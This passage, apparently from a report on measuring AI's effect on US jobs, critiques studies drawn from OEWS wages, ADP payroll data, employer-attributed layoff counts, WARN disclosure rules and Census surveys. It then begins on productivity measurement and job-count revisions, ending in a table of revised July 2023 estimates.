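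Averaging over all graduates could also hide harm to some of them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, scored college majors instead of occupations for AI exposure, so graduates kept the same score whatever job they took. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors. If a fifth of all graduates had such majors and the others were unaffected, employment among all graduates would fall by 1 point, which is hard to detect in three months of the household survey.

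Some of the disagreement also comes from when each study's data ends. Dominski and colleagues found a decline of 3% to 5% among young workers when they ended their comparison in 2025, and 8% only when they included data from 2026. Studies that stopped in mid-2025 therefore had a smaller effect to detect. An alternative method, which tracks each occupation quarter by quarter as AI improves, gives about 5% for the whole period.

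Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the decline. Dominski and colleagues cite some studies that found the market for exposed jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT appeared, and others that attribute the decline to remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely. Dominski and colleagues tested this explanation using the household survey's questions on telework. Their estimate hardly changed when they controlled for the change in each occupation's remote work, but fell by up to half when they also controlled for its level. They do not claim to have identified AI's causal effect. The most defensible reading is that young people are getting fewer jobs in exposed office work, and that AI probably accounts for some of the fall.

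### A wage result that OEWS can't support

Edlich and Slok reported in July 2026 that AI had reduced pay but had no detectable effect on employment. They defined high exposure as a score of at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure. Only 11 of their 321 occupations, employing about 5.8 million people, reached that score. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported that real wage growth in these occupations after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower than in the others, costing workers $28 billion a year. The 6.7-point gap comes from comparing average wage levels in 2023 to 2025 with those in 2015 to 2022, so it is cumulative, not yearly.

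The wages are the annual means for each occupation in OEWS, adjusted for consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) states in its OEWS *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". BLS designed the survey to compare occupations, industries and places at one time, and several of its features distort comparisons between years.

Each OEWS estimate combines six rounds of data, collected every May and November over three years. The May 2023 estimate includes only one round from after ChatGPT's release, the 2024 estimate includes three, and the 2025 estimate includes five. Half of the data in Edlich and Slok's "after" years therefore comes from before ChatGPT. BLS updates the older wages by assuming that pay in a detailed occupation changed in line with pay in a broader group of occupations. If AI held down only programmers'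 pay, the effect would appear in OEWS only gradually. Pooling therefore tends to hide a real effect, so it probably didn't create the 6.7% gap.

Changes in the survey's methods could have created an apparent AI effect on wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced a new estimation method in May 2021 and changed how it processes wages in May 2022. Before May 2022, it sorted the wages of private and local government workers into 12 ranges and assigned a value to each range. It now uses the exact wages that employers report, where it has them. Seven of the eight "before" years use the ranges, and all three "after" years use the exact wages. If the switch lowered measured pay in exposed occupations more than in others, the regression would attribute the difference to AI. BLS also phased in a new classification of occupations between 2019 and 2021. Adjusting for inflation can't correct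 for these changes because it doesn't affect β, the estimated AI effect. The year effect already absorbs a price change that is the same for everyone.

The paper's robustness check is another reason to doubt the 6.7% wage gap. Lowering the cutoff for high exposure to 0.4 shrinks the gap to 1.9%, and raising it to 0.6 shrinks the gap to 1.7%, which is not statistically significant. The 6.7% is more than three times as large as either estimate, although Edlich and Slok describe it as lying between them. Only four of the 11 occupations score between 0.5 and 0.6. If every occupation counted equally, those four would need to have lost about 15% relative to the others to produce the 6.7%. Yet none of them lost more than 5.4% in real terms between 2022 and 2024.

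A likely explanation is that the main regression used the raw score from 0 to 1 instead of the yes-or-no variable that the paper describes. The paper gives a separate estimate for blue-collar workers, which a yes-or-no variable could not have produced because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. With the raw score, 6.7% would be the gap between an occupation that scores 1 and one that scores 0. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between the groups would be about 3%, and the $28 billion would shrink in proportion.

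Edlich and Slok's largest estimate, a 24.3% loss for service workers, has the same weakness, and they advise caution because the sample is small. Only one service occupation, medical transcriptionists, reached the 0.5 cutoff, and its real pay fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024. Payroll records also conflict with the paper's main finding. Using those records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of young workers fell while pay changed little.

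Researchers who need the occupational detail in OEWS could compare May 2022 with May 2025. The two estimates share no rounds of data and use the same occupation codes and nearly the same wage method, though the earlier one includes answers collected during the pandemic. No earlier pair of years is equally comparable, so researchers can't run a placebo test. The household survey allows one and has data on earnings, but it collects them in only a quarter of its interviews each month. Using a quarter of the respondents doubles the minimum detectable change.

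## Using payroll, job-posting and career-profile records held by private firms

In a typical month, the household survey reaches 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. With 35 of them and the design effect of 1.5 assumed earlier, the minimum detectable change is about 48%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the survey's estimates for young developers, customer service representatives and home health aides often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next, which they attribute to the small samples.

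Payroll companies have far more records. ADP, the largest in the United States, handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs a public dashboard based on about 25,000 of those firms. These firms employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, of whom 7.4%, or about 340,000, were aged 22 to 25. That is enough to follow single occupations month by month.

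Economists studying AI also use privately held data on job advertisements and career profiles. Lightcast collects job advertisements from the web, and these show whom employers are trying to hire. Revelio Labs collects the career profiles that people post on professional networking sites, and these show their job titles and moves between employers.

### The ADP sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents ADP's gains and losses of customers from looking like hiring and firing. A smaller panel of firms, present since January 2018, covers a longer period before ChatGPT.

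Restricting the data to a fixed panel of firms overstates employment growth, because a firm has to survive to be included and surviving firms grow faster. Employment in the fixed panel rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for the whole country in the payroll survey. Without the restriction, employment at ADP's customers fell by 3.7%.

ADP's staff match more than 7,000 standard job titles to federal occupation codes, but about 30% of records have no job title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill these gaps with the worker's last known occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded. They report that their findings do not depend on this choice, though it affects the size of the decline. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations stood at 92% of its November 2022 level with the gaps left unfilled, 93% using only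 the last known occupation, and 88% using the next one as well.

The drop to 88% may be partly artificial. Filling in a missing occupation with the next one recorded can add workers to November 2022 but not to June 2026, the last month of data, which makes employment seem to fall. Less exposed occupations should be affected too, so the gap between the two groups is probably more reliable than the decline.

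### From a 16% decline to a 19% gap

The study ranks occupations by the Eloundou exposure score and divides them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the loss.

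This 19% has no statistical controls. The 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025 came from a regression designed to remove shocks to individual employers:

log(expected employment) = firm-by-group effect + firm-by-month effect + γ × group × month

The firm-by-month effect controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. The coefficient γ then compares young people in exposed occupations with young people in the least exposed occupations at the same firm.

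In August 2026 the researchers improved the matching of occupation codes, began filling in missing ones, and reran this regression. With the filters from their first release, the decline in the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (roughly percent) and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). The next most exposed group still showed a significant decline of 12.8 log points. Looser filters that keep more firms give significant declines of 6.8 and 11.3 log points, respectively. The 16% estimate for the most exposed young workers is therefore out of date. The 16% and 19% figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in the gap. By the simple method, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

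For the most exposed group, the decline within firms is less than half as large as the raw decline, so firms that employed many exposed young people may have cut back on young workers generally. High interest rates could have caused that, and so could AI if it let a firm shrink its whole workforce. The firm-by-month effect would remove both influences from the within-firm estimate.

The researchers also tested other explanations by adding controls to a regression that compares occupations. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are in parentheses.

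| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points (3.6) | −19.3 points (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
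| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Dropping computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference. Only controlling for education changes the result much, cutting the gap by half or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may be the channel through which AI works, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the control removes part of AI's effect. If something else hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the most and least exposed occupations barely overlap in their shares of workers with degrees. That share is no higher than 35% in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

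In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. In occupations where few have degrees, it rose in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, and this split is visible up to age 30. Dominski and colleagues also found, using the household survey, that the decline came mainly from young people without degrees.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have left exposed jobs less often, but firms have hired fewer of them. An age group needs constant hiring to keep its numbers up, because everyone aged 22 leaves the group within four years. A general hiring slowdown would therefore shrink the group even if AI had no effect, and the effect would be larger in exposed occupations because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap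 appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

Their most direct evidence of AI's effect uses Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how far users delegated an occupation's tasks to Claude outright. It didn't change significantly where users mostly worked alongside the model. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't predict this difference. But tasks that people delegate entirely tend to be routine, and routine office jobs might have been shrinking anyway.

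### Did the decline start too early?

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), argued in *The Trouble with Timing* that AI could not have caused the decline in the ADP data so quickly. Almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, the Census Bureau found only 3.7% of firms using AI in production. The economists place the turning point months before ChatGPT's release and blame the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which totaled more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

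Other data support the early start. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in unemployment claims records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. Career profiles also showed that people who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT, but attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. In their panel going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By around November 2022 it had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level. It then fell about 17 points further, and kept falling after interest rates had stopped rising and begun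 to come down. This explanation depends on hiring returning to its old level after a boom and going no lower, but firms that overhired might cut back further for a while.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. They conclude that rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

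They have also conceded part of the timing argument. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, they explain that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes some of those earlier declines, and AI probably accounts for less than the full 19%.

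### Is it remote work?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Young workers may learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere, which makes them less attractive to hire, and remote work overlaps heavily with AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler used Revelio profiles and job advertisements to calculate the junior share of new hires by state and occupation. AI exposure predicted a fall in that share when considered alone, but no longer did once they included remote work.

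Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work both included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a junior share 1.52 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2019. Remote work was associated with a slightly higher share.

The replication doesn't entirely favor AI as the explanation, because the AI estimate was already −0.64 points in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. It was also −0.59 in 2018, so the estimate can move by that much without generative AI. The two studies also define "junior" differently. Revelio assigns a seniority level to each job, while the ADP study uses the worker's age, so a 45-year-old starting over in an entry-level job is junior under Revelio's definition but not under the ADP study's. Applying both definitions to both datasets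 would show whether the disagreement comes from the definition or from the people covered.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Comparing occupations will probably not resolve this. Researchers could instead compare young workers in the same occupation at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not, and record whether each firm's staff work remotely. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall after adoption even where everyone works on site. If remote work is the cause, it should fall at remote firms whether or not they use AI. If interest rates are the cause, junior hiring at firms that depend on borrowing should have recovered as rates came down.

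Researchers can't currently run this test with ADP's data, because ADP removes the firms' identities before sharing the records, which prevents researchers from adding information on AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared states by their Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. But high-use states may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

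Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumé and job-posting data to study firms that were advertising for people to bring generative AI into the business. They found that junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. However, a firm that is already reorganizing might recruit AI specialists and stop hiring juniors as part of the same plan. The method also counts firms that only bought chatbot subscriptions as non-adopters, which would tend to hide part of any effect.

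A more convincing study would examine firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans. For example, a software company might add AI to a product its customers already use, a year before a rival does. If junior hiring fell at that company's customers first and at the rival's customers a year later, neither interest rates nor remote work would easily explain the order.

### Who is missing from the private data

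ADP's sample has very few firms with under ten employees. It has too many jobs in manufacturing, wholesale and occupations exposed to AI, and too few in shops, restaurants and hotels. It also leaves out new firms, so if young people moved from large companies to start-ups, the sample would show them leaving but not their new jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 grew 13.2 points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. In the Census survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and not statistically significant. Limiting the Census sample to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, hardly changed this.

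The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance, where young people in exposed occupations did 23.1 points worse than others in the ADP data and 21.3 points worse in the Census survey. In education, health and public administration, they did 7.4 points worse in the ADP data but 24.5 points better in the Census survey. The fall in young people's employment in office industries therefore looks well supported, but its size across the whole economy is very uncertain.

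Reweighting the ADP data by industry would not fix this. In a rough calculation from the five industry groups, replacing ADP's mix of young workers with the national mix shrinks the gap only from about 12.6 to 10.9 points. Reweighting counts ADP's hospitals and schools more heavily, but it can't correct for differences between them and the hospitals and schools ADP doesn't serve. Meng's identity implies that adding more customers of the same kind would not help either.

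Job advertisements miss many hires because employers often fill jobs through personal contacts or internal promotion without advertising online. One advertisement can represent one vacancy or fifty. Advertisements also don't record the age of the person hired, and some never lead to a hire. Wiles and Horton (2025) found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. If so, AI could make job openings rise while hiring falls.

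Career profiles cover people who find one worth having, so they represent consultants better than warehouse workers. Someone who loses a job may keep listing it for months, and a new graduate without a job may have no profile at all. Profiles are therefore least reliable for the people most likely to show displacement.

### Dependence on public statistics

Analysts usually reweight profiles by occupation, using public data such as OEWS, to correct for uneven coverage. If a database has half of all programmers and a tenth of all warehouse workers, each programmer's profile counts for two people and each warehouse worker's for ten. But if analysts update the weights every year, each occupation's total follows OEWS, which would be late to show a sudden fall in programming jobs. If they keep the weights fixed, a change in how many programmers have a profile looks like a change in how many programmers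 there are.

ADP also needs a public benchmark for its monthly jobs report. Its customers tend to grow faster than other businesses, so it lowers its growth rates using published counts from unemployment insurance records, according to ADP Research's *Jobs and data*. BLS corrects its payroll survey with the same records. An error in them would push both reports the same way, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

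Because these records rarely include occupations, weighting the ADP data to represent young programmers or young receptionists nationally requires surveys, which have their own problems. The Census Bureau, for example, revised the population estimates behind its 2024 survey weights because it changed how it estimates immigration. Without weights, the gap for full-time workers between the most and least exposed occupations is 4.2 points instead of 1.9, and the puzzling result for education, health and public administration shrinks by about half.

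The study of ADP data also uses public statistics at almost every other step. Its exposure scores depend on the Department of Labor's list of tasks, its pay figures on a BEA price index, and its education control on the Census survey. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to reweight a larger ADP sample in future versions of its dashboard, so the quality of the public totals will matter more.

The best public check so far comes from the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern by age and industry exposure, with lower hiring of young people, and found that interest rates played only a limited role.

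### When ADP stopped supplying the Federal Reserve

From 2018 until August 2025, ADP gave the Federal Reserve detailed payroll data covering about 20% of private-sector workers. The Fed's staff used it to estimate employment every week. On August 28, 2025, Fed governor Christopher Waller referred to the data in a speech arguing for lower interest rates. ADP then stopped providing it, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025).

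ADP has not explained why it ended the Fed's access to its employment data. GlobeSt's *Fed Loses Key Employment Data as ADP Ends Access* (2025) reports that, according to The American Prospect's sources, the company was displeased that Waller had confirmed the arrangement so explicitly. Fed chair Jerome Powell had already acknowledged the arrangement in a 2019 speech, so publicity alone does not seem to fully explain the decision. Powell reportedly wrote to ADP asking it to reverse the decision, and Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the company about it.

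The October shutdown then stopped the official jobs reports as well, which made the loss worse for the Fed. Later that month ADP began publishing a weekly estimate of the change in total private employment, averaged over four weeks. The first estimate showed a gain of 14,250 jobs a week. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, declined to discuss the halt with reporters, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*. The data the Fed had lost were more detailed than ADP's public reports, as Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) noted.

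The Stanford research also depends on ADP, which provides the records under an agreement that keeps them private. ADP can review the paper to prevent it from disclosing confidential information, and it supports the lab financially. None of this suggests that ADP has influenced the findings. If it withdrew access, however, the monthly series would end. Other economists can download the results by occupation and ask for the code, but they can't rerun the analysis on the payroll records.

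## Counting layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Studies of occupations and payroll records infer AI's effect by comparing groups of workers. Asking employers why they cut jobs requires no comparison group and no score for how exposed each occupation is to AI. Employers give their reasons in public announcements, in the notices they must file before large layoffs, and in surveys, but how often they mention AI depends a good deal on whether they are addressing investors, a state labor department or a statistician.

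### Announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, tallies the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same figures. Challenger has counted 214,218 AI-attributed cuts since it began tracking them in 2023.

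Economists at Goldman Sachs similarly counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Challenger's total through October was about 193,000. Both tallies include only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so their rough agreement doesn't show that either is close to the number of people AI has displaced.

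Both figures are tiny next to total layoffs. In a typical month of 2024 and 2025, JOLTS recorded about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges, a category that also includes firings for poor performance and seasonal jobs that end. Goldman's 208,000 over 42 months averages about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the JOLTS total. The table compares Challenger's figures with the same 1.7 million a month. The AI counts for January to November come from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

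| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share of announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% | 0.3% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 2.3% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 0.1% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 1.2% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 0.8% |

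Employers announced about 63,000 cuts a month in 2026, which is less than 4% of all layoffs. Challenger's data contain no reasons for the rest. There is no good reason to assume that the 21% of announced cuts attributed to AI holds for every layoff, which would give about 350,000 AI layoffs a month. Job cuts make the news mainly when a large company announces them, and large companies are also the most likely to use AI.

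The rise in AI's share of cuts from 5% to 21% also exaggerates the growth in AI-attributed cuts. They grew 2.6-fold, while cuts for other reasons fell by about half. Government cuts alone fell 92% from their 2025 level. If employers had announced as many total cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

An announced cut may also be years away. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry. One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Blumenfeld doesn't break the AI count down by company, but this pattern suggests that one plan may account for much of it. A company that spread 15,000 cuts evenly over four years would eliminate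 about 300 jobs a month, and some of those could be retirements rather than layoffs. The jump in the AI count from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November therefore reflects when companies published their plans, and is a poor guide to when workers lost their jobs.

### Blaming AI too much or too little

Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI-washing". The Congressional Research Service says outside observers suspect that employers do this to look innovative, when the real reasons are slow sales, earlier overhiring or changes in government policy. Public companies have an incentive to do it because investors want to hear about efficiency. More than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, mentioned AI and labor together when they discussed their third-quarter results in 2026.

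Other companies have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Employees may resist a new system if they think it will eliminate their jobs, and some politicians have proposed taxing companies that adopt AI.

Both errors can affect the count at once:

attributed cuts = a × T + F

The count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI includes some of the layoffs AI caused, plus layoffs with other causes that employers blame on AI. Suppose AI causes 30,000 layoffs a month. If employers announce a third of them and attribute them to AI, and wrongly blame AI for 5,000 others, the count is 15,000. If AI then becomes a more popular explanation, and both that share and the number of wrongly blamed layoffs double, the count rises to 30,000, although AI is causing no more layoffs than before. The count would match the true number by accident, and a third of the layoffs in it would have other causes.

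Employers may also mean different things by "because of AI". Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that companies were moving the money for some roles to AI, whether or not AI was replacing those jobs. A company that lays off recruiters to pay for computing capacity can truthfully cite AI, but the layoffs aren't displacement in the sense used here, because AI isn't doing the recruiters' work.

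The most common alternative explanation, "market and economic conditions", is just as vague. Employers cited it for 130,531 job cuts from January through October 2026, compared with about 121,400 for AI. It could include cuts at firms that lost customers to AI.

### Layoff notices

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, which usually means the loss of at least 50 jobs at one site. Some states have stricter versions. Unlike press releases, WARN notices are legal filings with a standard format, so they could in principle provide a consistent count.

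In 2025 the New York Department of Labor began asking employers to disclose on these notices whether a layoff is related to AI. According to Giella, no employer cited AI in the year after the change. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer she interviewed, blamed a lack of clear guidance on what counts as AI-related and on whether employers have to answer.

By Challenger's count, New York employers announced 19,756 cuts in November 2025. If they had cited AI as often as employers nationally did that year, they would have attributed about 900 of those cuts to it. The two sources don't cover the same layoffs, since a company based in New York may cut jobs in other states, and small cuts require no notice. Still, a count of zero is hard to believe when companies elsewhere were publicly citing AI. More likely, employers leave the box unticked because they gain nothing from ticking it. Citing AI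 to investors can make a company look efficient, but citing it on a government form gives unions and politicians a statement to quote.

Two more states have passed similar rules:

- Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. Employers there must address in their notices whether a cut is connected to AI or other technological change.
- California's takes effect in July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of the jobs lost to technology.

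Once all three states have data, researchers could compare notices that the same company files in different states. If a company cites AI in California but not in New York for the same round of layoffs, the discrepancy would probably come from differences between the forms.

New York's legislature also passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Because it covers hiring, it could capture effects that don't appear in layoff notices.

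### The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

No federal law requires employers to report whether AI caused a layoff. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The department would compile the data into a public report. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Representative Sara Jacobs, said the bill would also produce data on hiring changes and retraining.

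Both bills were still pending in early December 2026. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

A national requirement would cover more layoffs than voluntary announcements do, and a single definition would make employers' reports easier to compare. But the requirement would have the same gap as BLS's old question about jobs moved abroad, because a company that laid off workers after losing business to a competitor using AI would not report those layoffs as AI-related.

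### What firms tell the Census Bureau

Survey answers are confidential, which removes most of the incentive to impress investors or avoid criticism. In the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, the BTOS, more than 95% of firms said AI had not affected their employment. About as many of the rest reported increases as decreases, according to Goldschlag.

It is unclear from his summary whether the 95% refers to all firms or only to those that use AI. The difference is large because only 18% of firms used AI that winter. If the figure refers to all firms, as many as 14% of AI users could have cut jobs because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 10% of AI users used it to replace tasks. The 95% therefore probably refers to AI users, which would mean that fewer than 1% of all firms noticed any effect on employment.

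The answers on tasks help explain why so few did. Among AI-using firms, 44% used it to help workers do their jobs, and 11% said it had created new tasks. Of the firms that had automated tasks, 71% had automated only a "small number". Automating one task, such as typing in invoices, still leaves a bookkeeper with other work to do.

The survey counts firms, not jobs, so losses can exceed gains even when equal numbers of firms report increases and decreases. Suppose AI leads 100 firms with 10 workers each to hire one more person, and 100 firms with 1,000 workers each to cut 5% of their staff. The split is even, but the economy has gained 100 jobs and lost 5,000. Since large firms use AI more, the survey could easily miss a net loss of this kind.

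Goldschlag also expects such answers to become less reliable. A firm that has just bought its first AI tool can probably tell what changed. After several years, it will have reorganized departments and bought other software to go with the tool, and its managers may no longer know which changes affected headcount.

### Hiring that never happens

Companies that use AI to avoid hiring have no job cuts to announce and no layoff notices to file, and a manager whose headcount hasn't changed may well answer on a survey that AI has had no effect on employment.

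Researchers can ask companies directly whether AI has led to layoffs. For *Working with AI*, published on November 23, 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), about two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while interviewees at only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

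Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned. Two companies made decisions that no count of layoffs would include. One introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The other decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's databases themselves.

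These results fit the payroll evidence that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell through reduced hiring. But all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more heavily than most. The researchers picked them for variety, not to represent the economy, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, and managers may be reluctant to describe layoffs to a supplier. The two-thirds figure is therefore evidence of how companies use AI to reduce staffing, but it can't be used as a national estimate.

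Goldman has also modeled AI's total effect, and as of June 2026 it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is less than a tenth of the payroll survey's margin of error for a monthly change. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank's August research found a clear effect on hiring in employment data, but only in a narrow set of industries and workers.

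AI has also created jobs that a count of layoffs leaves out. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 more than the wider industry's trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count omits reduced hiring, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

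Some of the earliest job losses may not appear in US statistics. Many of the companies Anthropic interviewed had cut back on contractors, particularly those overseas. When an American company ends a contract with a call center in Manila, the workers who lose their jobs there don't appear in any of the American sources.

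## Measuring productivity when job counts are revised

If AI lets companies do the same work with fewer people, output per hour should rise even if no employer announces a layoff. The official measure is labor productivity, whose growth BLS calculates from output, adjusted for price changes, and hours worked:

productivity growth = (1 + output growth) ÷ (1 + hours growth) − 1

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates productivity from data collected for other purposes. To measure output, it starts with GDP and removes government, nonprofits and households, according to the technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The headline figure also excludes farms, and covers the remaining nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 76% of GDP. To measure hours, BLS starts with the paid hours recorded in the payroll survey, subtracts paid leave, and adds off-the-clock work reported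 in the household survey. It also uses the household survey for the self-employed. Errors in GDP or in either survey therefore carry over into the productivity figures.

### How BLS makes the job count

Employers report how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. BLS usually publishes its first estimate three weeks later, which leaves 9 to 16 days to collect the reports, according to *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, a paper by BLS staff members Manning and Mance. Some employers' pay periods end too late to meet the deadline, and some large firms that report centrally also miss it. BLS keeps collecting reports for another six weeks for its second and third estimates.

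GAO found that in 2024, about 60% of employers had reported by the first release and about 90% by the third. These percentages are much higher than the survey's response rate of around 40% because they exclude employers that decline to take part. GAO also followed the job count for one month, July 2023, through all its revisions.

| Published | Estimated job growth in July 2023 | New information |
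|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 | None (first estimate) |
| September 2023 | 157,000 | Late reports from employers |
| October 2023 | 236,000 | More late reports |
| February 2024 | 184,000 | Unemployment insurance records for March 2023 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 | Unemployment insurance records for March 2024 |

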